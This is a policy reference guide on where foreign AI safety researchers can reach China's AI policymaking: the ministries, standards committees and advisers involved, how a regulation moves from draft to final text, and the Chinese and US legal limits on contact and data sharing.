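# Points of access to China's AI policymaking for foreign safety researchers

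## How China makes AI policy and where outside experts come in

The Communist Party's leadership and a handful of ministries and agencies make China's AI policy, with advice from institutes, committees and scholars. China has separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, chatbots, the labelling of AI-generated content, and AI companions, and companies use technical standards to comply with these rules. It has no single AI regulator and, as of late 2026, no general AI law.

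Foreign AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, have a stake in these rules because Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models. Few of them will ever meet the officials who write the rules. Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, while powerful people often have neither the experience nor the inclination to talk to outsiders. An access point is a body or event through which someone outside the Chinese system can present an idea to people who shape policy. Given the pattern Sheehan describes, it will more often lead to an adviser than to an official.

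### The Party commissions and the ministries

The Party and the state have separate hierarchies, and the Party outranks the state. Party commissions made up of senior leaders give direction in fields such as cyberspace, science and foreign affairs. The State Council, China's cabinet, oversees the ministries and issues the large development plans. Almost all AI regulations come from the level below these bodies. Leaders higher up approve the regulations but, according to Sheehan, seldom get into the details.

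In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) could trace many provisions to think tanks and academics, but none to Xi Jinping's personal intervention. Xi had set broad goals, however, and no official would contradict his stated wishes. He has since taken a more public part in AI policy. According to China Daily's *China steps up AI growth, governance* (2026), he was due to open the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and set out China's position on governing the technology.

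Five bodies below that level matter most to a safety researcher.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator that has written and enforced most of the country's binding AI rules. It also serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Its original job was to control online content, but in the past two years it has also turned its attention to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks, the risks of AI agents, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. It remains largely domestic and, as far as Sheehan knows, has little practice discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

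The role of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is less clear. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but no one has published the arrangement. Sheehan has heard, but could not confirm, that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group. It is also unclear how well the coordination works. Publicly, the NDRC has appeared second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023, and it leads the "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. In July 2026 its spokesman Jiang Yi also called for a system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI risks, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

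The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) probably led the drafting of the 2017 national AI plan, and its expert committees issued early principles on AI ethics. Since a 2023 reorganization, it has served as the office of the Party's science commission. It now advises the leadership on where science is heading, funds major projects, and has a mostly indirect role in domestic AI rules.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the CAC's regulations, and its subordinate institutes do much of the technical work behind them. The legislature removed MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At the same session, lawmakers ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. That agreement is the responsibility of the fifth body,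 the foreign ministry, which runs China's AI diplomacy through its Department of Arms Control. The department's head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The foreign ministry is not a signatory to the CAC's main AI regulations.

### The two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. Xi's 2018 demand that AI be *anquan*, reliable and controllable can be translated either way, as can the "algorithm *anquan* self-assessment" that companies must file with the CAC.

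In practice, *anquan* has often meant content control. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes a draft standard from October 2023 that set *anquan* tests for chatbots. It required that less than 4 percent of each training dataset be objectionable and that a model give acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts, on subjects including ideology, politics, race and gender. But a government-backed framework from 2025 uses the same word for extreme risks, including loss of control. Foreign researchers can therefore judge what a document covers better from its list of risks than from a title such as "AI safety standard".

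### The kinds of document an idea can end up in

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' plan | State Council or the Party's Central Committee | Ministries and local governments, as a statement of priorities | "AI+" plan, 2025 |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone within its scope, including the state | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI article since its 2025 amendment |
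| Departmental rule | The CAC, usually with other ministries | Companies that offer the service in China | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Mandatory national standard | National standards authorities | Companies within its scope | Labelling method for AI-generated content, 2025 |
| Recommended national standard | National standards authorities | No one by itself | Basic security requirements for generative AI services, 2025 |
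| Voluntary framework | Expert bodies under the CAC | No one | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 |

A document's rank does not always match its practical effect. The "AI+" plan covers six areas, listed in CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, that range from technology and consumption to global cooperation. It shifts money and official attention but gives developers nothing specific to comply with. The new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of any AI provision in the table, but it directs the state to support innovation and strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out that the article creates no detailed duties for companies.

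Departmental rules do create such duties, but courts can make only limited use of them. Zeng Lin, a lawyer, told the prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报 that judges can use the generative AI measures to work out what care a company owed, but not as the direct basis for finding copyright infringement (*破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, 2026).

Standards fill in what the rules leave vague. The 2025 labelling measures require a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and the mandatory standard specifies how to make them. Recommended standards are not binding on paper, but they can become so in practice, because companies must register public chatbots with the CAC, and in 2023 regulators began withholding acceptance until a model's safety satisfied them. Sheehan compares the resulting system to licensing. The draft tests with the 4 and 90 percent thresholds grew out of these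 exchanges between regulators and companies, and later developed into the recommended standard in the table. A researcher with a better way to test models may therefore have more influence through a recommended standard than through a sentence in a national plan.

Voluntary frameworks come earliest and are the least binding, but they are useful for forecasting later rules. Framework 2.0, from September 2025, listed dependence on human-like AI among its main ethical risks, ahead of loss of control, according to ChinaTalk's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends*. Three months later, the CAC published a draft regulation on that dependence. This sequence does not prove that the framework caused the regulation, but Sheehan reports that the framework's list of risks is also guiding new batches of technical standards.

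### From public debate to final text

Sheehan describes the process as a funnel with four layers: events in the world, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue over solutions, and the bureaucracies that write the policies. Proposals move back and forth between the layers. The regulation on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, is the best-documented case.

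**Public debate.** In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, published a rebuttal the same month, and in September 2017 its website carried three attacks on recommendation algorithms in three days. The Party was evidently worried that software was now choosing the news. In April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

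**Expert studies.** Early in 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee held workshops with companies and academics, drafted an industry pledge and wrote technical requirements, which had become a certification scheme by 2020. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee put both technologies on its five-year list of legal problems to solve. Sheehan attributes their inclusion to the CAC's own campaigning.

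**Ministry drafting.** A bureau inside the CAC then wrote the text. The CAC knows content control well but AI less well, so it relies heavily on outsiders. Officials may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation, and they ask some of these experts to draft passages. Sometimes they form an official drafting group. The choice of experts depends partly on which bureau is in charge and whom its head already knows. Published drafts do not name the bureau, but readers can often identify it from the office that receives the comments.

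**Public comment.** The draft circulates among the other CAC bureaus and then the other ministries before the CAC publishes it and invites comments from companies, experts and ordinary citizens. The CAC published this draft on 27 August 2021.

After the ministries discussed the draft again, the CAC and three other agencies signed the regulation on 31 December. The final version added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, most likely at the request of the market regulator, which was one of the signatories. Late changes like this come from bargaining between agencies, which outside experts can hardly see, let alone join.

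A published draft can still change substantially. The generative AI draft of April 2023 required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated it with unusual freedom, and the July version was much less restrictive. But anyone who waits for the draft before thinking about a rule has only about four weeks to comment, while the expert studies for the algorithm rules began more than two years before the draft. The CAC issued its draft rule on human-like AI on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January, as SiliconANGLE's *China outlines rules to regulate human-like AI companion apps* (2025) reported. According to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, the final text came out on 10 April 2026, with the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market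 regulator as co-issuers, and took effect on 15 July.

### Where three kinds of adviser enter

Ministry-owned bodies get involved at the study stage and stay involved afterwards. CAICT is the leading example. Its staff ran the 2019 committee, and it also evaluates and certifies AI products, so its staff see a problem both before a rule exists and once companies have to comply with it. The China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT body, does research for the government and supports industry associations, but has less of a track record in AI.

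Standards committees mostly work after a regulation is issued, turning its general duties into tests. The important one for AI is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which sits under the CAC. TC260 also co-published Framework 2.0, so it now has a role earlier in the process too. Its new working group on AI safety and security, WG9, leads many of the standards that follow from the framework.

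Scholars take part in AI policymaking through public debate and through consultations during drafting. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that academics in China often serve as main conduits for policy ideas. One of their examples is Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, an outside adviser to the State Council. Officials do not always publicly name the experts they consult, though some scholars publicize their role themselves.

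This is also the channel through which foreign ideas have demonstrably travelled. The algorithm regulation contains a clause protecting workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, a subject far from the CAC's usual concerns. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that it came from a magazine exposé of September 2020 about food-delivery riders, which caused a national outcry. The reporter had drawn on Chinese sociologists, and they in turn had built on American work, including Nick Seaver's on algorithms as culture. No foreigner lobbied anyone. (The police, meanwhile, were detaining the leaders of delivery workers' strikes, so sympathy for an argument did not extend to people who organized around it.)

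A second case is weaker. During the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use, and the regulation later created a registry of company algorithms. But the Chinese legal scholar Liu Deliang had proposed a registry in 2016, and Sheehan treats New York only as a possible inspiration.

Companies also try to influence policy, with mixed results. In 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed the neutral term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes". The CAC adopted the term and the institute's much broader definition, and regulated more of the industry than the earlier debate about face-swapping had suggested it would.

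### The AI law that is still in preparation

The State Council announced work on a national AI law in 2023, and Sheehan expected a draft that year or the next, but none has appeared. On 3 November 2026 an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, told a press conference that the government would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, along with separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) added that China still had no such national law.

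The official legislative plans for 2026 are less definite than the statements at the press conference. The legislature's plan, quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), lists AI among its preparatory projects, to be debated if circumstances allow. The State Council's plan mentions comprehensive AI legislation in its preface, but not among the fourteen bills the council intends to submit, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. A law in 2027 is possible, but neither plan includes a commitment to pass one.

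On 24 September 2026, a group of scholars at Zhejiang University released its own draft AI law, with eight chapters and 99 articles, according to 红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). Academics told Caixin that the draft is meant to protect users while addressing companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms, in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). Such drafts have no official standing, but they give foreign researchers the names of Chinese scholars who are working on the wording of an AI law. The government has not yet named its drafters. The State Council's plan names a drafting ministry for each of its fourteen bills but none for AI, and the legislature's plan leaves the job to "the relevant parties".

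## How to judge whether a body is open and whether it has influence

Officials seldom name the people they consult, so outsiders have to infer from public evidence which bodies have influence and which are open to them. Openness means what foreigners are allowed to do with a body and can do in practice. Influence means how directly the body's work ends up in binding rules, standards, tests or advice to leaders. A body can have a lot of one and almost none of the other. For example, a university institute may welcome foreign visitors but have no effect on rules, while the CAC bureau that writes them meets no foreigners.

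### A ladder for openness

| Rung | What a foreigner can do | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Read drafts, reports and test results | The documents themselves, in Chinese as well as English |
| Open events | Attend and ask questions | Registration terms, accounts by outsiders who went |
| Written comments | Respond to a draft | The consultation notice, with its deadline and address |
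| Invited talks | Present work to staff or a committee | Agendas and speaker lists |
| Joint papers | Write with the body's researchers | Author lists and affiliations |
| Visiting posts | Work inside for weeks or months | Fellowship notices, names of past visitors |
| Formal membership | Take part in internal meetings | Membership rules and rosters |

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, is open in several ways. It published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in Chinese and English in a single file. Observers from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, attended its spring meetings in Zhuhai and described them in SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*. It also accepted comments on a guide to how AI agents interact from 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*.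 That two-week comment period is about half as long as the CAC's for a draft regulation.

The same committee also shows that the level of access depends on who is asking. On 20 March 2026 it publicly invited organizations to join WG9, its AI safety group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*. The group first met eleven days later. It has 89 members, and SESEC found the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm among them. Because the invitation was for organizations, an academic in Munich can comment on a WG9 draft but cannot join, whereas an engineer at Siemens (China) might attend its meetings.

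A roster is good evidence of who belongs to a body but weak evidence that they are active, so it helps to find a record of a meeting as well. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as co-lead of the programme, alongside Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). According to the World Internet Conference (2026), more than 50 experts from around the world later discussed the framework of the programme's report on frontier AI risks. Foreigners evidently take part, but judging the programme's influence also requires knowing where the report goes afterwards.

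Some openness is aimed mainly at foreigners. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes, gave the English-only website of one "Chinese AI Safety Network" as one reason to doubt the network's importance. A body that publishes nothing in Chinese is probably not trying to persuade Chinese officials.

### A ladder for influence

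| Rung | What the body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | Publishes opinions and proposals | The Zhejiang University scholars' draft AI law |
| Advice to ministries | Answers officials' questions, sits on expert committees | Scholars consulted on the algorithm regulation |
| Testing for regulators | Runs checks that help decide whether a product may launch | Safety tests behind the CAC's registration of chatbots |
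| Drafting standards | Writes technical requirements that companies follow | TC260's working groups |
| Drafting binding text | Writes regulations or mandatory standards | CAC bureaus |

Tests of AI models belong on the third rung only if a regulator uses the results. CAICT runs a platform called Fangsheng that tests models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, companies probably take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score impresses customers.

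The voluntary frameworks are hard to place on this ladder. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators can use Framework 3.0 as a yardstick for companies.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

**Legal mandates** are the best evidence of who is entitled to write a rule. In June 2026 the national standards administration announced 29 mandatory standards, one of which covers the security of AI agents (国家标准委, 2026). For that standard, it made the CAC responsible, entrusted TC260 with the work, set a term of 18 months and named three drafters: China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. But a missing mandate proves little, because some arrangements are unpublished, including the NDRC's coordinating role and the status of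 CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its AI safety institute. Sheehan was told that CnAISDA sits under the NDRC.

**Drafting credits** show who took part, but seldom who wrote what. The preface to a draft TC260 guide on AI application security from January 2026 credits 51 people and 22 organizations, including two state banks, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and data centres belonging to several ministries. It does not give anyone's employer or show which clauses they worked on. Credits can also be selective. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which announced Framework 3.0, named only two of the compilers, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, and mentioned the others only collectively, as institutes and companies.

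**Chairmanships** reveal lines of authority. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, according to the agenda published by SESEC (2026), so the committee's work has a short path to the regulator. A chair's personal views are another matter. At WG9's first meeting its chair, Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for countries to explore recognizing each other's evaluation results, as Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported. Four days later TC260 published six priority areas for 2026, and mutual recognition was not one of them. (It may simply be a subject for diplomats rather than for a list of standards.)

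**Lectures to the Politburo**, the Party's top leaders, are rarer and more impressive, but it is easy to read too much into them. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at its 2018 study session on AI, and in 2021 co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence. The invitation shows that the leadership trusted him to explain the technology, but not that he raised those risks in the lecture or that anyone acted on what he said. It also doesn't mean that foreign researchers can reach him. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considers Peng Cheng Laboratory, which he directed at the time of the survey, a less suitable partner because of its close links to the military.

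**Interviews** can reveal what nobody publishes, and they are the source of most of what outsiders know about the consultations behind the algorithm regulation. But people who advised on a rule have reason to exaggerate their role. Interviews also tend to explain a general shift better than a particular decision. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, for example, Sheehan describes Chinese groups that raised safety issues and got "some level of traction with leadership". His account is informed, but it doesn't show whose argument persuaded the leadership.

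**A body's own claims** deserve the least weight, unless someone with power has endorsed them. After Framework 2.0 came out, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a commentary calling the framework's aim of keeping AI under human control a "major leap". China Daily noted that the commentary appeared on the CAC's official website. The CAC evidently found the laboratory useful for explaining its policy, but the commentary doesn't show whether the laboratory shaped that policy.

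The most persuasive case for influence combines several of these signs with evidence from the regulation's text. Sheehan starts with a finished regulation, breaks it into its terms and requirements, and searches earlier articles, reports and state media for each one. A distinctive phrase that appears first in a scholar's paper, then in a committee report and then in the rule is stronger evidence than any job title. Even so, two people can arrive at the same idea independently, especially when both have read the same foreign paper.

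### Whether access and power exclude each other

Sheehan wrote of government talks that accessible people often lack power and powerful people are often hard to reach. Such talks provide the clearest examples. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side at the 2024 AI talks with the United States, through its department for North America and Oceania. A China specialist told Axios (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026) that Beijing often sent diplomats without technical AI expertise. The CAC has power but is hard to reach. It is in charge of the testing rules, but its extensive contact with American technology companies dates from the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market.

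An ordinary division of labour would produce this pattern. Diplomats meet foreigners for a living, and a domestic regulator gains little from doing so.

Zhou Bowen does not fit the pattern. He chairs the group that writes AI safety standards, and in the summer of 2026 he and Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, spoke at a safety forum in Shanghai with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist, according to AI Safety in China. The founding of CnAISDA is also hard to reconcile with the pattern. Sheehan reports that foreign contacts told China it would need a safety institute even to be considered for an international network, and that Chinese experts then pressed the government to create one. The people with foreign contacts persuaded the government to create an institution, but it is unclear whether CnAISDA has any power beyond that of its members.

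So this is only a tendency, as Sheehan's "often" implies, but it is a strong one, and it also appears inside bodies that look open. WG9 has foreign-invested members, but the three drafters of the mandatory agent standard are all Chinese and state-linked, so a foreign company can attend meetings without taking part in the drafting. None of the 22 organizations named in the January guide is foreign either, though that guide predates WG9. The wider academic debate may have even less effect. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged that much of it had limited influence on policy, while the CAC worked through TC260.

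A foreign member among the credited drafters of a WG9 standard would count against the tendency, as would regular technical discussion between foreign researchers and the CAC staff who write rules. The specialist quoted by Axios would look at whether China sends technical experts to the government talks. The evidence is also skewed, because foreigners mostly know the Chinese experts who talk to foreigners. They may overrate those experts' importance, and they will miss any powerful official who prefers to listen privately.

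### Routing three proposals

A proposal should start with the ministry responsible for the issue, because a body under a different ministry will have to pass it from one bureaucracy to another. The best clue to which ministry is responsible is which agencies issued the latest rule on the subject, and in what order they signed it.

**A test for biological misuse** would measure how much a model helps someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen. The CAC would most likely own this test, because it controls pre-release testing and oversees the frameworks that list this risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered Framework 2.0's treatment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse part of a significant evolution, and according to a September 2026 headline in AI Safety in China, the CAC has flagged risks at the intersection of AI and biology. The record on standards is less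 encouraging. An early draft of TC260's 2024 guidance on generative AI mentioned producing biological weapons as a long-term risk, but the committee's first draft of a national standard based on the guidance left out long-term risks, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*.

WG9 is therefore the eventual target, but a poor place to begin. The test first needs technical backing, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has relevant experience, since its SALAD-Bench already covers requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. It would be easier to start with the working group on biological evaluations that NTI, an American non-profit, set up with Concordia AI for experts from China, the EU, Britain and the United States. If the proposal is for joint risk assessment rather than a test, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association is a better match because it called for such assessments in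 a joint statement with NTI (2026).

**A shutdown requirement for AI agents** falls much more clearly to one body, the CAC. It is listed first, ahead of the NDRC and MIIT, on the agent guidelines reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In Sinocism's translation, a CAC official included "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks that prompted the guidelines. The mandatory standard is due around the end of 2027, and SESEC reports that its provisions already include emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations.

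Asking China to require a shutdown function would therefore be redundant. The drafters would benefit more from a method for checking that the function works, for instance when an agent has started tasks on other machines. They also face objections that the definition of an agent is unclear and that binding rules are premature, so a narrow, testable requirement is more likely to be accepted than a broad one. TC260 is the formal route, and the three drafting organizations are the ones to persuade. CAICT is a secondary option for agents in industry, which fall under MIIT.

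A cross-border incident report form has to satisfy two owners, one of them in China. On the Chinese side, TC260 has issued guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents, though AI Safety in China found only a brief reference to frontier risks in them. Any form that ignores the guidelines' categories will create extra work for Chinese companies. TC260 and CNCERT are the natural bodies to consult about the Chinese requirements.

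The other half is a matter of diplomacy. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled another round of talks for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first round took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations and that the commerce ministry announced it, so the foreign ministry may not be the right contact. An American researcher would do best to give the form to both the US delegation and Chinese experts in unofficial dialogues, such as those at Tsinghua.

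Researchers from other countries are not part of that channel. They could start with the World Internet Conference's expert committee or with their own government's contacts in the Chinese foreign ministry. According to AI Safety in China, the committee has proposed a UN-centred system with early warning and emergency response. Whichever route they choose, the form needs an agency at each end that can assess a report and act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without capable agencies, leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

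## Laws and security rules to check before making contact

Before contacting a Chinese body, a researcher has to check the laws of both China and their own country. Emailing a professor about a published paper raises almost no legal questions in either. More serious questions arise when a foreign organization pays for an event in China, when someone requests or shares unpublished material, or when a Chinese expert needs permission to travel.

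### Foreign organizations working in China

China's law on overseas non-governmental organizations, in force since January 2017, applies to foundations, think tanks, associations and other non-profits from outside the mainland. It gives them two lawful ways to work there. An organization that wants a lasting presence must get a Chinese government body in its field to agree to supervise it, then register a representative office with the police. An organization planning a single workshop or project can instead work through a Chinese partner, such as a university or a state institute. The partner gets any required approvals and files the activity with the police at least 15 days in advance. A filing lasts up to a year.

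A Chinese partner also takes a risk, because the law forbids Chinese groups and individuals to accept funding or commissioned work from an overseas organization that has neither registered nor filed with the authorities. An institute that stops replying after an offer of funding may just want to avoid the paperwork.

Other state rules govern exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between research institutes in the natural sciences and engineering. A computer scientist from a foreign university who gives a seminar at Tsinghua therefore normally needs Tsinghua's approval and the right visa, but doesn't need to file with the police. A safety non-profit that pays for the same seminar probably does need to file.

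The law also bars overseas organizations from "political activities", a term it doesn't define. A workshop on how to test models will probably be easier to file than one on what China's AI law should contain.

### Secrets, devices and data

The revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. It extends protection beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data, materials and items related to "national security and interests", again without defining the phrase. A foreigner can break the law by prying into such material or buying it, even without working for a spy agency.

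Even interviews with policy advisers can come close to this line. An interviewer who asks for an unpublished draft, or for a laboratory's results on an unreleased model, leaves the Chinese contact to guess whether the answer concerns a national interest. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, makes the guess harder because it also protects "work secrets", unclassified matters whose disclosure would do some harm. It is safer to ask for published documents and to take a refusal as final.

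State security officers can inspect electronic devices with approval from a city-level chief. Since 15 September 2026, immigration officers can also require electronic data from travellers when checking their identity and reason for travel, under Article 3 of the new rules translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy, and a foreigner who makes a false statement can be banned from entry for one to five years. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) describes the same duty of truthfulness for foreign visa applicants. The invitation letter should describe the meetings actually planned, and the visitor's laptop should hold only what the trip requires.

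Serious trouble is harder to predict. The US government has said that China improperly detained the American political analyst Min Zin in Yunnan on 3 June 2026. China said Min Zin was suspected of breaking Chinese law. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the case shows the range of people China could stop from leaving may be "quite wide" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The article does not connect the case with AI.

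China's data export rules mostly bind the Chinese partner. Since the CAC relaxed them in March 2024, data from academic cooperation can leave China without a security assessment if it contains no personal information and no "important data", a category that the authorities are supposed to identify by direct notice or public announcement. A log of a model's answers to test questions would normally qualify. Conversations with real users contain personal information, so the partner may have to file a contract or apply for an assessment, depending on how many people are involved and how sensitive the information is. A separate catalogue restricts exports of certain technologies, including some in AI. A Chinese engineer who shares an unpublished method without a licence could break that rule.

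### Approvals and travel for Chinese experts

Officials and employees of state institutes usually need permission to meet a foreign organization or travel abroad, and universities often handle such requests through a foreign affairs office. An invitation works better if it arrives months ahead, names whoever is paying, and includes an agenda the invitee can show to a superior.

Leading AI experts also face travel limits. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives against travelling to the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). A year later the NDRC summoned two founders of Manus, an AI agent company that Meta had bought, and questioned them about foreign investment rules. They were then told they could not leave China, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts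 Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

By May 2026 the limits had broadened. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any trip abroad. MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) traced the measures to the police ministry's exit-entry administration and said they affected founders, elite researchers, top engineers and senior executives. In September some of their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Bloomberg added that this was not a blanket ban and that its scope was unclear.

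The published law is narrower than this. Article 4 of the September rules allows an exit ban on a Chinese citizen who has violated export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, of the law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities may not restrict people solely because of their occupation or employer. Yet the approvals that Bloomberg described seem to be required solely on those grounds, so they presumably rest on unpublished instructions. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the approval requirement an exit ban applied informally and without judicial review.

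It is uncertain how far these travel limits apply to safety researchers. The 2026 reports name companies, but Newtalk notes that earlier limits covered researchers in sensitive fields and some leading scholars. A professor of AI governance may be able to travel even if a colleague who trains large models cannot. If someone declines an invitation, it doesn't necessarily mean they aren't interested.

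### US export controls and the Entity List

American export controls apply to items, so they can bind people who are not American. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology in the United States, American-origin items elsewhere, and some foreign products made with American technology. Unpublished technical knowledge can count as technology, and showing it to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export.

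The regulations do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. They also exclude an unpublished manuscript or dataset that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors or reviewers, as long as the researcher intends to make it public if it is accepted. Most academic work on AI safety falls within these exclusions.

The Entity List adds licence requirements for named foreign organizations. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, effective 25 March 2025. The bureau said it did so because BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernization, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. Supplying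 BAAI with any item subject to the EAR now requires a licence, with a presumption of denial. The entry also covers certain foreign-made items and four aliases, including Zhiyuan, the name most Chinese colleagues know the institute by.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, explain what dealings with listed organizations remain possible. The table applies them to BAAI.

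| Dealing with BAAI | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Sending hardware, software or unpublished technology subject to the EAR | Needs a licence, which the bureau will presumably refuse |
| Showing such technology or source code to a BAAI employee, in the US or abroad | May need a licence |
| Sharing published papers, data or code | Free |
| Joint fundamental research intended for publication | Results are free, but data fed into the project may need a licence |
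| Talking, meeting or attending an event | Not forbidden, but any transaction is a "red flag" that calls for care |
| Downloading or buying something from BAAI | No ban, but American-origin items call for extra checks |
| Bank transfers | Not forbidden in themselves, unless they finance an illegal export |
| Working with a separately incorporated subsidiary | Not automatically covered, provided it isn't a front |

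An academic with a second post at BAAI is the easiest case to miss. The bureau applies the restrictions on a listed university to its employees but not to its students. By the same logic, the restrictions on BAAI would apply to someone on its payroll who writes from a Tsinghua address.

The rules for subsidiaries may change soon. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending the controls to companies at least half owned by listed entities, then suspended it. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension only until 10 January 2027.

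Of the main institutes in this reference, only BAAI appears to be on the Entity List. Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, Tsinghua, Peking University and Beijing-AISI were not on it when the bureau stopped adding names in October 2025, and the bureau had added none by 26 June 2026, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). That pause may not last. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved DeepSeek and more than a hundred other firms for listing, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. A researcher should search the US government's Consolidated Screening List on the day of any transfer.

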